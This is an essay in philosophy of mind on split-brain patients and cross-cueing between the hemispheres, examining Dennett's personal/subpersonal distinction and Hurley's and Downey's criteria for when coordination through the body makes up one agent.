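# Personal and subpersonal explanation, and when parts that coordinate through the environment make up one agent

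## The question and the split-brain case

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts on its own intentions and for reasons. An adult human being is the standard example, and in ordinary life each human body counts as one agent. Counting agents is harder when a system's parts influence each other mainly through movement and sensation, with one part acting on the body or the surroundings and another sensing the result. Philosophers and neuroscientists have examined this possibility most closely in split-brain patients, also called split-brain subjects, who have had their corpus callosum cut to treat severe epilepsy. The corpus callosum is the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two hemispheres of the brain.

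In *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, Schechter (2018) imagines how a split-brain subject might get round an experimenter's precautions. The experimenter shows the word "CAT" only to the subject's right hemisphere, then asks him to name what he saw. His left hemisphere, which controls his speech, has not received the word. So he uses a finger of his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, to trace the letters C-A-T on the back of his right hand. The left hemisphere receives the touch, and he can now say "cat". For this supposition, Schechter cites *Self recognition and social awareness in the deconnected minor hemisphere* (Sperry, Zaidel and Zaidel, 1979), a study of two patients.

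On one description, a man reminded himself of a word, much as he might have done by writing a note. On another, two agents share his body and one sent the other a message. On a third, nobody sent a message, and the tracing was part of the machinery of a single mind that happened to run across the skin instead of inside the skull. The finger moves in the same way whichever description is correct, so deciding between them requires a criterion that watching the finger more closely cannot provide.

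### The operation

Epileptic seizures usually begin in one hemisphere, and the most violent kind spread quickly to the other. Surgeons reasoned that cutting the bridge of nerve fibres between the hemispheres might spare one side and allow the patient to stay conscious. Sperry (1977), in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness*, estimates that this bridge has over 200 million fibres. The surgeon van Wagenen performed the first operations on humans and published on them in 1940. The neurologist Akelaitis examined the patients afterwards and found very little wrong with them. Schechter suggests that this was partly because the cuts were probably incomplete and partly because nobody yet knew how to test for the effects.

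A session with Bill Jenkins, whom the surgeon Vogel had operated on in 1962, led to the right way of testing split-brain patients. A psychologist, Edwards, gave Jenkins a standard test in which the subject arranges coloured blocks to match a pattern. Jenkins used both hands, as the rules required, and scored zero. Vogel's colleague Joseph Bogen and a graduate student, Michael Gazzaniga, persuaded Edwards to let Jenkins try one hand at a time, and he did well with his left hand alone. Edwards objected that Jenkins was supposed to use both. In Schechter's telling, Edwards was trying to measure Jenkins's abilities, while Bogen and Gazzaniga were trying to measure those of his right hemisphere.

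A commissurotomy cuts the corpus callosum and several smaller bundles of fibres, whereas a full callosotomy leaves two of those bundles, the anterior and posterior commissures, intact. Schechter counts people who have had either operation as split-brain subjects. Neither operation divides the brain stem or the other structures below the cortex.

For days, weeks or months after surgery, subjects may be unable to speak or find that their left hand does not do what they want. Most then report that they are well, and their families agree. Some complain of lasting trouble with the left hand, which unbuttons a shirt they are trying to button or takes things they don't intend to buy off a supermarket shelf. Such incidents are rare, and outside the laboratory it is generally impossible to tell a split-brain subject from anyone else.

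### What each hemisphere receives and controls

Split-brain experiments depend on the fact that the two hemispheres have different sensory inputs and control different parts of the body. Schechter's account of the arrangement comes to this:

| | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Right half of the visual field | Left half of the visual field |
| Fine touch | Right hand | Left hand |
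| Smell | Mainly left nostril | Mainly right nostril |
| Hearing | Both ears, the right more strongly | Both ears, the left more strongly |
| Hand control | Mainly right hand | Mainly left hand |
| Speech | Yes, in most people | Often none |

The row on vision refers to halves of the visual field, not to eyes, since each eye supplies both hemispheres. When a person fixes her gaze on a point, visual information from the left of that point goes to the right hemisphere, and vice versa. In cats and monkeys, experimenters also cut the crossing of the optic nerves, so that a patch over one eye is enough to blind one hemisphere. There is no medical reason to do this to people with epilepsy, so with human subjects experimenters have to control where the person is looking. Visual information reaches the hemispheres in the same way in people with intact brains, but their corpus callosum makes it available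 to the other side almost at once. In a split-brain subject it largely stays in the hemisphere where it arrived, though later experiments complicate this account. In *Visual integration across fixation*, for instance, a patient who was very poor at matching items across the midline could combine them when the task forced him to go step by step.

Roger Sperry described the best-known split-brain experiment of this type in 1968. The subject looks at a mark in the middle of a screen. A dollar sign to the left of the mark and a question mark to the right appear together, and then the screen goes blank. When the experimenter asks what he saw, the subject says a question mark. When asked about the left side, he says that he saw nothing, or that he doesn't know. The experimenter then has him close his eyes, puts a pencil in his left hand and asks him to draw what he saw. He draws a dollar sign.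 If the experimenter asks what he has just drawn while his eyes are still shut, he answers without hesitation that it was the question mark. When he opens his eyes he corrects himself, and he may add that he has no idea why he drew a dollar sign, or that he drew it by mistake. When asked again about the left of the screen, he concedes that a dollar sign might have been there.

The first of Schechter's two explanations of this behaviour traces the path of the information. The dollar sign reached only the right hemisphere, which in this subject controls the left hand but produces no speech, so it could affect the drawing but not the spoken answer. The left hemisphere received nothing about a dollar sign until the subject looked at the paper. The experiment is famous as a demonstration of separation, but the information did eventually pass from the right hemisphere to the left, by way of the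 hand, the pencil, the paper and the eyes.

The other explanation uses different verbs for the same events. The right hemisphere *saw* the dollar sign and *drew* it. The left hemisphere *assumed* that the drawing was of the question mark and was *startled* when the eyes opened. Such verbs ordinarily describe a whole person, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explaining what a person does from explaining what the person's parts do to mark this difference. Schechter takes the dispute over split-brain subjects to be about whether the second explanation is accurate or only a convenient shorthand. Sperry thought it accurate. He concluded that the operation leaves "two conscious minds or selves within the one cranium", though he conceded that no direct evidence could firmly prove it. Schechter reports in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Split brains* (2017) that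 most philosophers have resisted this conclusion. One of their reasons is that the subject seems to be one person.

### Cross-cueing

Cross-cueing occurs when information passes from one hemisphere to the other through the subject's own movements and the sights, sounds and touches they produce. Experimenters treat it as a nuisance, which is why they ask the subject to keep his eyes closed while he draws.

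The simplest case is a movement everybody makes. When something appears suddenly on the left, the eyes turn towards it. This brings part of it into the right half of the visual field, where the left hemisphere receives it. Split-brain animals do this too, and nothing about it suggests an intention to inform anyone.

Facial expressions are harder to classify. Sperry reports that a subject who gives a wrong answer aloud may shake his head in disgust or look irked when his right hemisphere has the information needed to answer correctly. Sperry offered these reactions as evidence that the right hemisphere is aware of what is going on, not as signals. But a head shake can work as a cue if the left hemisphere picks it up, whether or not anything in the subject meant it as one. In *Unity and Objectivity* (1994), the philosopher Susan Hurley lists facial expressions among the external means by which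 the hemispheres can pass information.

The letter-tracing looks like a strategy. Its only use is to get a particular word to the left hemisphere, and it requires choosing letters and a patch of skin that the left hemisphere can feel. If any form of cross-cueing involves a sender with a purpose, this one does. But the sender and the receiver could still be the same agent, since people also leave messages for themselves. The term "cross-cueing" covers the glance, the scowl and the tracing, so using it does not settle how many agents are involved in any of them.

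These signals need not leave the body to count as coordination through the environment, because each influence leaves the brain and comes back in through the senses. Downey (2017), in *Split-brain syndrome and extended perceptual consciousness*, draws the boundary in the same place, applying the word "external" to factors outside the brain, whether in the body or in the world beyond it. By this standard the back of the hand and the sheet of paper are both part of the environment, but the brain stem is not. Sperry found that emotion passes promptly between the hemispheres, presumably through the intact brain stem, and to the extent that it takes that route, it is not cross-cueing. Downey reserves "external factor" for something that is part of what a person's perceiving consists in, not merely one of its causes. That is a much stronger claim than saying that information passed through the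 environment, since ink on paper can carry a message between two people without being part of either one's mind.

### What Hurley asked, and what there is to count

Hurley raised the general problem with an example from the lecture she was giving. She sees a listener's face and hears her own voice, and these two experiences belong together in one consciousness. Her experience of seeing the face and the listener's experience of hearing her voice happen at the same time but don't belong together in this way. She asked what makes the difference, and in particular how we should distinguish "communication, co-ordination and duplication of information between separate units of consciousness" from activity within one such unit.

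The exchange of information alone cannot settle how many minds there are. Two people in conversation come to share much of the same information and remain two people, while the regions of an intact brain also have to pass information to one another and usually count as parts of one mind. Some philosophers have thought that no further explanation is to be found. Derek Parfit, for example, held that several experiences can simply be the objects of a single state of awareness, and that this fact needs no deep explanation. That may be acceptable for Hurley and her listener, since everyone agrees that they are two people. It helps little with the man tracing letters on his hand, because people disagree about whether he has a single state of awareness. Hurley wanted a principled account that would cover the pathological cases as well as the easy ones, but she admitted that there might not be one,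 and that the cases might differ in various ways, with no right answer for some of them.

Her question is about consciousness, but in a split-brain case we can also ask separately how many agents, subjects, minds and persons there are. An agent forms intentions and acts on them for reasons, while a subject has experiences. A mind is a system of beliefs, memories, desires and other mental states that work together as one thinker's do. A person is the sort of being whom others hold to promises and praise or blame, and here Schechter points to how firmly we expect a single answer in ordinary practice. When a friend promises something, we judge how likely she is to keep her word, and we don't make separate estimates for two beings inside her, one reliable and the other not.

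The counts might differ because each depends on a different condition. Someone awake under a paralysing drug may feel a great deal but be unable to do anything, whereas a company can adopt a plan and carry it out, although few people suppose that it feels anything. In the split-brain case, experience could conceivably divide while decision does not, or the patient could remain one person with two sources of decision. Sperry's phrase "minds or selves" leaves out these possibilities.

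Schechter presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: a split-brain subject has two minds, a split-brain subject is one person, and each person has exactly one mind. Thomas Nagel, in the first philosophical article devoted to these cases (1971), considered the possible numbers of minds and found each unacceptable. Most philosophers since have rejected one of the first two claims. Schechter rejects the third, at least for this small group of people, and concludes that a split-brain subject is one person with two minds.

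Schechter does not claim that every split-brain subject has two minds. The patients differ in how independently their hemispheres work. She believes the two-minds claim is true of four patients, P.S., V.P., J.W. and L.B., and likely true of a fifth, C.K., but it may well be false of N.G. This variation could suggest that there is no definite answer to how many minds these subjects have. Schechter accepts that they fall somewhere between the ordinary case and a clear case of two minds in one body, but she worries that starting from the view that there is nothing to count discourages people from examining the evidence closely.

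## Personal and subpersonal explanation

Dennett introduced the distinction in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), using pain as his example. A woman touches a hot stove, knows that she is in pain and that the pain is in her hand, and snatches her hand away because it hurts. Dennett held that this is all we can say about the episode in the vocabulary we use for people. If we ask how she can tell that the sensation is a pain, or where it is, she has no further answer, because she doesn't work it out from anything.

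There is more to discover, but it belongs to a different kind of account. Nerves carry signals from the burnt skin towards the brain, and other nerves carry signals to the muscles of the arm. An investigator could trace this route and explain why the arm moved when it did without coming across anything the woman would call a pain. Dennett contrasted the "explanatory level of people and their sensations and activities" with the "sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". When we move to the second, he wrote, "in a very real sense we abandon the subject matter of pains as well". As Dänzer (2023) points out in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, Dennett was distinguishing two ways of describing and explaining, not two sorts of thing inside the head.

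Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, explains why Dennett wanted the distinction. Many philosophers thought they had to either identify pains with brain states or accept that non-physical things exist. Dennett rejected both options because he thought that talk of pains and talk of brain states belong to different kinds of explanation. He credited Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein with the idea that explanations of what people do and feel end sooner than philosophers expect, and that more detail about the underlying mechanisms does not extend them.

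### An ordinary act explained twice

An unforced action shows the contrast more clearly than snatching a hand from a stove, which leaves little room for choice. In Rupert's *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, Sarah goes to the kitchen because she wants a sandwich and believes she will find the ingredients there. This explanation shows why going to the kitchen was sensible and what it depended on, since she would have gone to the car if she had believed the bread was still in it. Hornsby makes the same observation about someone who boards a bus because he thinks it goes to Westminster.

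On her way, Sarah has to cross the room without walking into the table. Light strikes cells in her retinas, and signals travel from there through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station deep in the brain, to the visual cortex at the back of the head. This processing helps to guide her steps. Sarah does not need to know anything about it, and nobody would ask for her reasons for activating her retinal cells. A psychologist might describe some of the same events by their functions, saying that one stage detects edges and another estimates distances. That description is still subpersonal, because a part of Sarah's visual system detects the edges, rather than Sarah herself.

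These explanations do not compete, because one explains why Sarah went to the kitchen and the other explains how she was able to get there. The two explanations of Sperry's split-brain experiment are related less simply. One traces the path of the information and is subpersonal. In the other, the right hemisphere *saw* the dollar sign, which applies a verb from personal explanations to what looks like a part of a person. Whether this is legitimate depends partly on how we understand Dennett's distinction.

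### Three distinctions that do not match it

In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Rupert lists twelve features by which philosophers have tried to recognise the personal level, including being conscious, being rational and belonging to the whole organism. These features often occur together, so people can easily treat one of them as the definition.

The first confusion is to treat "personal" as meaning "conscious". Most people believe that oranges are not green, although few have ever considered the matter. If a man asked to pick out the green fruit leaves the oranges in the bowl, this belief helps to explain what he did, even if he never consciously thought about it. A personal explanation can therefore appeal to something unconscious, as Freud's did when he attributed hidden wishes to his patients. So when a split-brain subject reports that he saw nothing on the left of the screen,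 a personal explanation could still mention the dollar sign. Elton (2000), in *Consciousness*, defends the narrower claim that consciousness is found only at the personal level. The orange example does not refute this claim, because all conscious states could be personal even if some personal states are unconscious.

Others equate the distinction with the difference between rational explanation and merely causal explanation. Wilfrid Sellars had separated a "space of reasons", in which we ask what someone ought to think or do, from a space of causes. Philosophers influenced by him, notably John McDowell, understood Dennett's personal level as belonging to the first. But the woman at the stove did not reason her way to removing her hand. Her pain explains what she did, and this explanation is personal even though it cites no belief or desire. Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*,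 uses Dennett's choice of pain to make this objection. Hornsby can reply that the same person has the capacity to suffer and the capacity to act for reasons, and that we understand her in both respects together. This is a good reason to keep pain at the personal level, but it concedes that some personal explanations do not give reasons. Causes are not confined to the subpersonal level either, since Hornsby herself holds that what people do depends causally on what they think.

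In 1978, Stephen Stich distinguished doxastic from subdoxastic states. Doxastic states are beliefs and similar states, which a person can become aware of and combine with other beliefs in reasoning. Subdoxastic states carry information that the person cannot use in this way. For example, Noam Chomsky's theory of language learning attributes stored rules of grammar to children who could not state them, and David Marr's theory of vision includes early calculations from the intensity of light that nobody can introspect. Philosophers now often call doxastic states "personal" and subdoxastic states "subpersonal".

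Drayson shows why this is a mistake. Stich assumed that subpersonal theories describe beliefs too. On Jerry Fodor's theory, for instance, to believe something is to stand in a certain computational relation to an internal representation. If Fodor is right, a subpersonal theory of Sarah will include her belief about the sandwich, which is a doxastic state. The burnt hand is a counterexample in the other direction, because the pain belongs in a personal explanation but is not a belief.

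Drayson uses an example from José Luis Bermúdez to show how this confusion can undermine an argument. Bermúdez describes Fodor's theory as a hypothesis about subpersonal architecture. He argues that because subpersonal states are cut off from conscious evaluation and self-criticism, the theory cannot explain how people evaluate their own thinking. His description of the theory is true if "subpersonal" covers every state the theory posits, but his claim that subpersonal states are cut off is true only if the word means "subdoxastic". No single meaning makes both premises true, so the conclusion does not follow.

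### Whether the parts explain what the person does

Hornsby thinks that the personal level is autonomous, meaning that accounts of a person's parts cannot re-explain what a personal explanation has already explained. She contrasts people with gases. The gas laws relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and the theory of moving molecules explains why those laws hold. On her view, nothing is related to Sarah's wanting a sandwich in the way that the molecules are related to the pressure.

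Hornsby's argument begins with Descartes, who held that the soul moves the body by moving a gland in the brain. When someone raises her hand, her soul presumably wills that the hand should move, not the gland. If the soul moves the hand directly, it has a magical power over something at a distance from it. If it moves the hand by way of the gland, it would have to know how moving the gland affects the hand, and rational beings have no such knowledge. Hornsby then replaces the soul with an event in the brain. A bit of brain cannot move a hand directly, and it does not know how to get a hand moved by doing something else first. She concludes that the trouble came from looking for agency where there was no agent, and not only from the soul's being non-physical. A person can move her hand when she wants to, and the right answer to how she does it is that she just can.

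Physicalists will protest that they never credited an isolated bit of brain with such powers. Hornsby expects this reply, and says the comparison is meant to expose what their account leaves out. She is convincing on that narrower point, which also applies to the split-brain case, since a hemisphere without an arm does not draw anything. Her argument does not rule out explaining how a person can draw by describing the brain, the arm and their connections together. Hornsby accepts this, and gives subpersonal psychology the task of finding out what enables people to move, see, calculate and recognise faces. But she denies that the answers tell us why people act as they do.

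On the functionalist reading, as Drayson presents it, a personal explanation applies psychological terms to a whole person and a subpersonal explanation applies them to the person's parts. Psychologists in the 1960s had begun to break down large capacities, such as perceiving depth or understanding a language, into smaller ones that they assigned to separate subsystems. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's 1974 model of working memory uses the same method. It explains how a person keeps directions in mind by describing one component that rehearses speech-like sounds, another that handles visual and spatial information, and a third that coordinates the other two. No component remembers the directions as the person does, but together they account for her remembering them.

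Critics raised two objections to this method. One is that it applies to a part what is true only of the whole, as if the hydrogen in water had to be wet because water is. According to Drayson, Dennett replied that the parts of a brain do behave enough like people for the same terms to be appropriate, and that this is a discovery rather than a mistake in reasoning. The other objection is that explaining an intelligent person by positing intelligent little agents, or homunculi, leaves those agents to be explained in turn. Dennett answered that the regress ends if each team of agents is less intelligent than the agent whose abilities it explains, because the tasks eventually become so simple that no psychological terms are needed.

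The first reply bears on the split-brain case. If parts of ordinary brains can properly be said to discriminate and evaluate, then an experimenter who writes that the right hemisphere recognised a picture may be describing one component of a single mind rather than a second thinker. But the fact that such verbs can be used this way is no reason to think they are only shorthand, so the functionalist reading leaves the number of minds open.

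Drayson thinks Dennett's purpose from the start was to defend subpersonal psychology, but Dennett's 1969 book contains evidence against this. Dänzer notes that Dennett then rejected attributing beliefs and inferences to functional subsystems as misguided, although he allowed that states of the nervous system could have content. By 1978 he considered it coherent and useful to treat such subsystems as little agents. The functionalist reading therefore fits the later Dennett better than the earlier one. This gives some support to Hornsby's claim that he changed his mind, even if he never announced a change in the distinction itself.

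### A neutral version, and a denial

It may be better to leave the relation between the levels out of the definition, since philosophers disagree so much about it. Bermúdez treats it as an open problem, sometimes called the interface problem, of how everyday explanations of what people do connect with the explanations cognitive scientists give. He distinguishes several kinds of answer. Autonomists hold that the two kinds of explanation are independent. Functionalists look for a person's states and capacities in the organisation of her parts. On a co-evolutionary view, the two kinds of explanation develop together, and each may lead us to revise the other.

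Drayson does not think these all answer the same question. She argues that autonomists such as Hornsby use Dennett's labels for Sellars's distinction. A 2026 conference abstract, *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, replies that Dennett gave a different kind of answer for each of three topics. He was an autonomist about pain. He was closer to the functionalists about reasons, since he held that what makes a reason someone's real reason is that an event with the same content is among the causes of her action. He was prepared to revise ordinary language about awareness, and replaced "aware" with two technical terms, one for awareness that the subject can report because of what reaches a speech mechanism in the brain, and one for awareness that does not depend on reporting.

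The two terms suit Sperry's subject well, because he lacks the reportable kind of awareness of the dollar sign but might still have the other kind. Both terms apply to the whole person, although the tests for applying them concern his parts. The abstract concludes that autonomists and functionalists share one neutral distinction and disagree about how its two sides are related. Its evidence is limited to what Dennett meant in a single book, and an author can hold three views without all three being correct. Still, that evidence is enough to show that the original distinction did not include the functionalist answer.

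Dänzer reaches a similar position by a different argument. He recommends a "thin" distinction, which anyone can use whatever they believe about how minds and brains are related, over a "thick" one that has a theory built in. He also argues that the distinction should apply first to statements. If it sorted states into two groups, a belief that turned out to be identical with a brain state would belong to both. He instead classifies a statement by what it is "transparently about", which is roughly what it presents as its subject, whatever else its words turn out to pick out. "Sarah believes that there is bread" is about Sarah in this sense, even if her belief is a pattern of activity in her cortex. An explanation then counts as personal or subpersonal according to the statements that make it up.

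Rupert would rather give up the distinction, at least where it supports talk of levels. He objects to the assumption that questions about persons form a separate domain in which philosophers can ignore what scientists discover about brains. Lisa Miracchi, for example, denies that seeing a waterfall and hallucinating one must have a mental state in common. She allows that the same processing may underlie both, but says this is no objection because the processing is merely subpersonal. Rupert thinks this substitutes a label for an argument. Someone could dismiss the anatomy of the split brain in the same way, by saying that the number of persons is a question for the personal level.

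Rupert's main argument comes from the practice of cognitive science. He says that scientists construct models of data, such as reaction times and verbal reports, and prefer the model that best accounts for the data. He has found no case in which they rejected a better model because a worse one agreed with independent claims about persons. He uses this against the view that we know before doing any science that people can see, remember and decide, and that scientists must then find the mechanisms. He expects the best models to be mixed, perhaps including beliefs and conscious states alongside processes that nobody can introspect. He therefore accepts that there may be beliefs, conscious states and even selves, but not that they occupy a level of their own.

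Rupert argues that when psychologists report how many subjects took part in an experiment, they count organisms only to keep track of which data came from which body, so the count doesn't commit them to whole persons. The early tests on Bill Jenkins support this, since neither his single body nor the separate scores for his two hands settled how many agents were present.

These considerations count against Hornsby's position more than against Dänzer's. Rupert accepts that the distinction can be drawn coherently, but he objects to what philosophers infer from it. We can still ask whether a statement is about Sarah or about her visual cortex, but the answer does not justify ignoring the visual cortex.

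### The intentional stance

A couple of years after his book appeared, Dennett described a strategy he called the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance towards a thing treats it as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. We usually predict other people's behaviour this way. The strategy also works for a chess computer. If we assume that it wants to win, we can expect it to defend its queen, even if we know nothing about its circuits. On Dennett's later view, a whole is an agent, in the only sense he thinks we need, if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well.

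Dennett applied the stance even to thermostats and the subsystems of a person. Hornsby complains that this removes what made the personal level distinctive. In 1969 Dennett gave reasons and pains a place only in explanations of people. If we may now attribute beliefs to Sarah and to a part of her visual system in the same sense and for the same reason, the two levels differ only in that one concerns a whole and the other its parts. Hornsby adds that Dennett explains why a person behaves *as if* she had beliefs by supposing that her subsystems behave as if they had simpler ones, which would mean that neither she nor her subsystems actually believe anything.

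Her remedy is to separate actual attributions from "as if" attributions. A word processor that capitalizes the first letter after every full stop behaves as if it believed its user wanted a capital there, but it has no beliefs, whereas the user really does want things. Psychologists can go on treating subsystems as if they had beliefs without making their theories any worse.

Elton disagrees with the charge that Dennett abandoned his distinction, and argues that Dennett's work keeps the personal and subpersonal levels sharply apart. Dennett also moved some way towards realism in "Real Patterns" (1991), where, as Drayson reports, he took words such as "belief" to refer to complex dispositions to behave. This answers the worry that beliefs are fictions, but not Hornsby's other worry, because a subsystem can have complex dispositions too.

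When a split-brain subject goes shopping, an observer can usually predict his behavior very well by treating him as one agent with one set of beliefs and desires. In Sperry's experiment, the observer seems to do better by supposing that there are two agents, one of whom has seen a question mark and the other a dollar sign. If successful prediction is all there is to being an agent, the number of agents appears to change with the situation and with what the observer wants to predict. Dennett could accept this, but Hornsby could not. Her own distinction, however, requires a way of telling actual believers from things that merely behave like them. She reserves actual beliefs for beings to whom the full range of our psychological concepts is suited, and people disagree about whether a split-brain subject's body contains one such being or two.

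### Part of which whole

On each of the rival readings, subpersonal explanations are about parts, and a part is always a part of something. Hornsby adds that nobody can say what the personal level is without mentioning whole beings of some particular kind. Calling an event subpersonal therefore relates it to a whole we have already picked out, which matters when we count agents.

The whole need not be a person in the sense of someone who makes promises and takes the blame for breaking them. McDowell draws the same contrast for a frog, while denying that "person" literally applies to frogs, and Tyler Burge prefers to speak of the "individual" and "subindividual" levels. But not every whole with parts is of the right sort. A body of gas has molecules as its parts, and nobody explains the behaviour of the gas or the molecules by what they feel or want. Rupert gives another reason when he observes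 that a human body has a height and its arm does not, yet this difference creates no new level of reality.

One event can also be described in both ways, depending on which whole it is related to. When a clerk decides to approve a loan, the decision is part of a personal explanation of what the clerk did. The same decision is one part's contribution in an explanation of how the bank came to lend the money. If the bank counts as an agent, the decision relates to the bank somewhat as a subsystem's work relates to a person, and the clerk is still fully an agent.

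Someone who calls the processing in a split-brain man's right hemisphere subpersonal may mean only that it goes on in a part of him. That is true, but it leaves open whether the part also belongs to a thinker of its own. If she means that no such thinker exists, she has assumed an answer to the question of how many thinkers there are. The tracing of C-A-T on the back of a hand can likewise be described in two ways. Relative to the man as a whole, the exchange between his hemispheres is part of how he manages to say the word. Relative to two smaller agents, if there are two, it is an act that one performs and the other perceives. Hurley does use the personal/subpersonal distinction to count agents, by asking whether the signalling between the parts is deliberate or automatic, so she has to say whose deliberate act it would be.

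## Hurley's test: whether the signalling is deliberate or automatic

Hurley came to her test by thinking about the few people who are born without a corpus callosum, whom researchers call acallosal. In a note to the published text of her 1993 lecture, *Unity and Objectivity*, she pointed out that they pass almost all the tests of unity that split-brain patients fail. They pass even when they have to keep their eyes on a fixed point, which should stop their hemispheres from exchanging information by glances or head movements. They therefore seem to have a unified consciousness without a corpus callosum.

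This might be because other nerve fibres connect the hemispheres inside the brain, or because the hemispheres exchange information through the body and the surroundings. Hurley thought the first explanation more plausible for real people, because the second does not easily explain their success when their eyes are still. Brain imaging supports her view. An image on AudiologyOnline shows an abnormal bundle of fibres joining the two hemispheres through the midbrain of someone born without a corpus callosum. But Hurley also wanted to know what would follow if the second explanation were true of someone.

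### The argument from a missing corpus callosum

She imagined an acallosal person who had relied since infancy on movement and sensation to bring together the information in her two hemispheres. Hurley developed the case in chapter 5 of *Consciousness in Action* (1998) and returned to the subject in *Action, the Unity of Consciousness, and Vehicle Externalism* (2003). Her reasoning comes to this:

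1. People born without a corpus callosum can have a unified consciousness, so unity does not require that particular bundle of fibres.
2. In most people the corpus callosum helps to unify consciousness by giving each hemisphere information that the other has received.
3. Movements of the head and eyes, together with the sensations they cause, could do the same work for someone who had always depended on them.
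4. Whatever does the same work in unifying a person's consciousness has the same status, whether it is inside or outside the brain.
5. So a loop through the body or the surroundings could be part of what realises a single consciousness.

The conclusion is that the laws of nature allow such a person to exist. Hurley did not claim to have found one.

Downey treats Hurley's argument as a version of the parity principle, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers published in the same year. They held that a process outside someone's head is part of her thinking if it would count as part of her thinking had it happened inside her head. Their best-known example is a notebook that its owner always carries and consults as readily as other people consult their memories. They argued that what is written in it can be among the owner's beliefs.

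Claims of this sort concern the vehicles of mental states, meaning the physical processes that realise them. When someone thinks that the beach is a long way off, her thought is about a distant place, but the activity that realises it could still be entirely in her brain. Vehicle externalism is the view that such activity sometimes extends beyond the brain. This is a stronger claim than that what we do affects what we experience. If a woman turns her head and sees a dog, the movement helps to cause her experience, and Hurley called this kind of dependence "instrumental". Hurley concluded that some movements could be part of the process that realises an experience, rather than only a cause of it.

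Premise 3 relies on a remark by the psychologist Marcel Kinsbourne, who thought the absence of a corpus callosum biologically trivial because small changes in orientation give both hemispheres the same information. This is not enough for the premise, since two people can have the same information and remain two. The corpus callosum must do more than give both hemispheres the same information, and the loop would have to do whatever else it does. Hurley accepted in 1994 that a causal route outside the nervous system could support a unified consciousness only if it met the right functional criteria, and that she had not yet specified them.

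### The two criteria

Hurley did not think that every loop of this kind unifies a mind. She compared two people whom an experimenter prevents from moving their eyes. For her imaginary acallosal person, this might temporarily divide her consciousness, as an operation could, because it would remove something that had been holding it together. For a patient who had recently had split-brain surgery, it might only interrupt communication between two consciousnesses that were already separate. Both people use the same movements, so the difference must lie in how they use them.

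Anatomy does not account for the difference either. Hurley noted that a patient with multiple personalities may seem to have separate centres of consciousness although his corpus callosum is intact, while people without a corpus callosum seem to have only one centre. The patient also cannot settle the matter by reporting that he feels like one person. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* sets out her reason, which she called the "just more content" argument. Adding the thought that two experiences belong together does not explain what unites them in one consciousness, because we can then ask what unites that thought with the two experiences.

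In the 1998 book, as Downey reports it, Hurley offered two criteria:

- If the use of the loop is deliberate and accessible at the personal level, this is evidence that two separate centres of consciousness are cooperating.
- If the use of the loop is automatic and needs no conscious intervention, it belongs to the subpersonal level, and we can take the hemispheres and the loop to form one system with a single consciousness.

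A patient who passes information between his hemispheres soon after surgery falls under the first criterion, and Hurley compared his hemispheres to two agents working together. If the signalling later became automatic, she thought we would have no principled reason to deny that his consciousness was unified again. On this view, the number of centres in a patient can change even if no nerve fibres grow back.

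The criteria separate some of the events that are all called "cross-cueing". Turning the eyes towards a sudden movement is automatic, which counts in favour of one centre, whereas tracing C-A-T on the back of a hand looks deliberate, which counts in favour of two. But the same man could do both within a minute, and it would be odd to conclude that his consciousness had joined and split again in that time. In Hurley's imaginary case, the important thing is the means of coordination the person has depended on all her life. This suggests a better way to apply the test, which is to look at how a patient's hemispheres usually coordinate and give little weight to any single signal.

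### Cross-cueing as a skill

Downey thinks that what Hurley considered possible has happened. He proposes that split-brain subjects learn a skill, which he calls "constitutive cross-cueing", and that with enough practice they use it without noticing. His model of learning comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who divided learning a skill into five stages. Downey places the first stage at the personal level and the last wholly at the subpersonal level. A subject who went through all five would therefore go from meeting Hurley's first criterion to meeting her second.

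| Stage | How a chess player at this stage plays | Downey's split-brain example |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Follows fixed rules, whatever the position | N.G. points with her chin before she points with her hand |
| Advanced beginner | Recognises a kind of situation, such as a weakly defended king, and applies a maxim to it | R.M. handles objects in ways that sometimes reveal what they are |
| Competence | Concentrates on one task and sets others aside | A patient combines the words "ten" and "o'clock" in a drawing |
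| Proficiency | Sees at once what to aim for but has to work out the moves | L.B. makes a triangle with his hands and says "teepee" after a tree appears on his left |
| Expertise | Sees what to do and does it without deliberating | C.C. names familiar objects from slight cues |

Most of these examples come from a 1990 paper by Joseph Bogen, who had helped to devise the early tests on Bill Jenkins. Bogen described tricks that patients use to name aloud an object held in the left hand. Some stretch a rubber band or prick themselves with a pencil, which gives the left hemisphere a sensation it can recognise. In the other direction, a patient may talk himself through a task so that his right hemisphere can hear the instructions. Patients rarely if ever meet, so they probably don't learn these tricks from each other. Downey thinks this makes it plausible that cross-cueing can arise without a plan,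 and he finds further support in studies of split-brain monkeys that tilted their heads.

N.G. had been pointing quickly at her choices in a test, but partway through she began to pause, move her head until her chin pointed at one of them, and only then point with her hand. When the experimenter asked her to keep her head still, she went back to pointing quickly. Downey takes the pause, and how easily she stopped moving her head, as signs that she was acting deliberately. The pause is some evidence for this. Her stopping is much weaker evidence, because people can also stop doing things they never decided to do. For example, someone tapping her foot without noticing can usually stop as soon as a neighbour complains.

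R.M. took his tests four months after surgery. He could hold a pencil properly in his left hand but could not name it until it was in his right. When the experimenter gave his left hand a watch, he held it to his left ear and called it a pencil. He put a pipe in his mouth and called that a pencil too. But he struck the table with an ashtray in his left hand and named it as soon as he heard the sound. He also named a pair of glasses once he tried to put them on.

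Downey describes these as largely unsuccessful attempts at cross-cueing. We could at least as naturally say that R.M. was using the objects. People hold watches to their ears and put pipes in their mouths, and R.M. had reason to do so whether or not his left hemisphere needed a clue. Striking the table with an ashtray is odder and looks more like a signal. If the other actions were not signals, then four months after his operation R.M. was already receiving useful cues from behaviour that had no communicative purpose, so he does not illustrate an early and deliberate stage.

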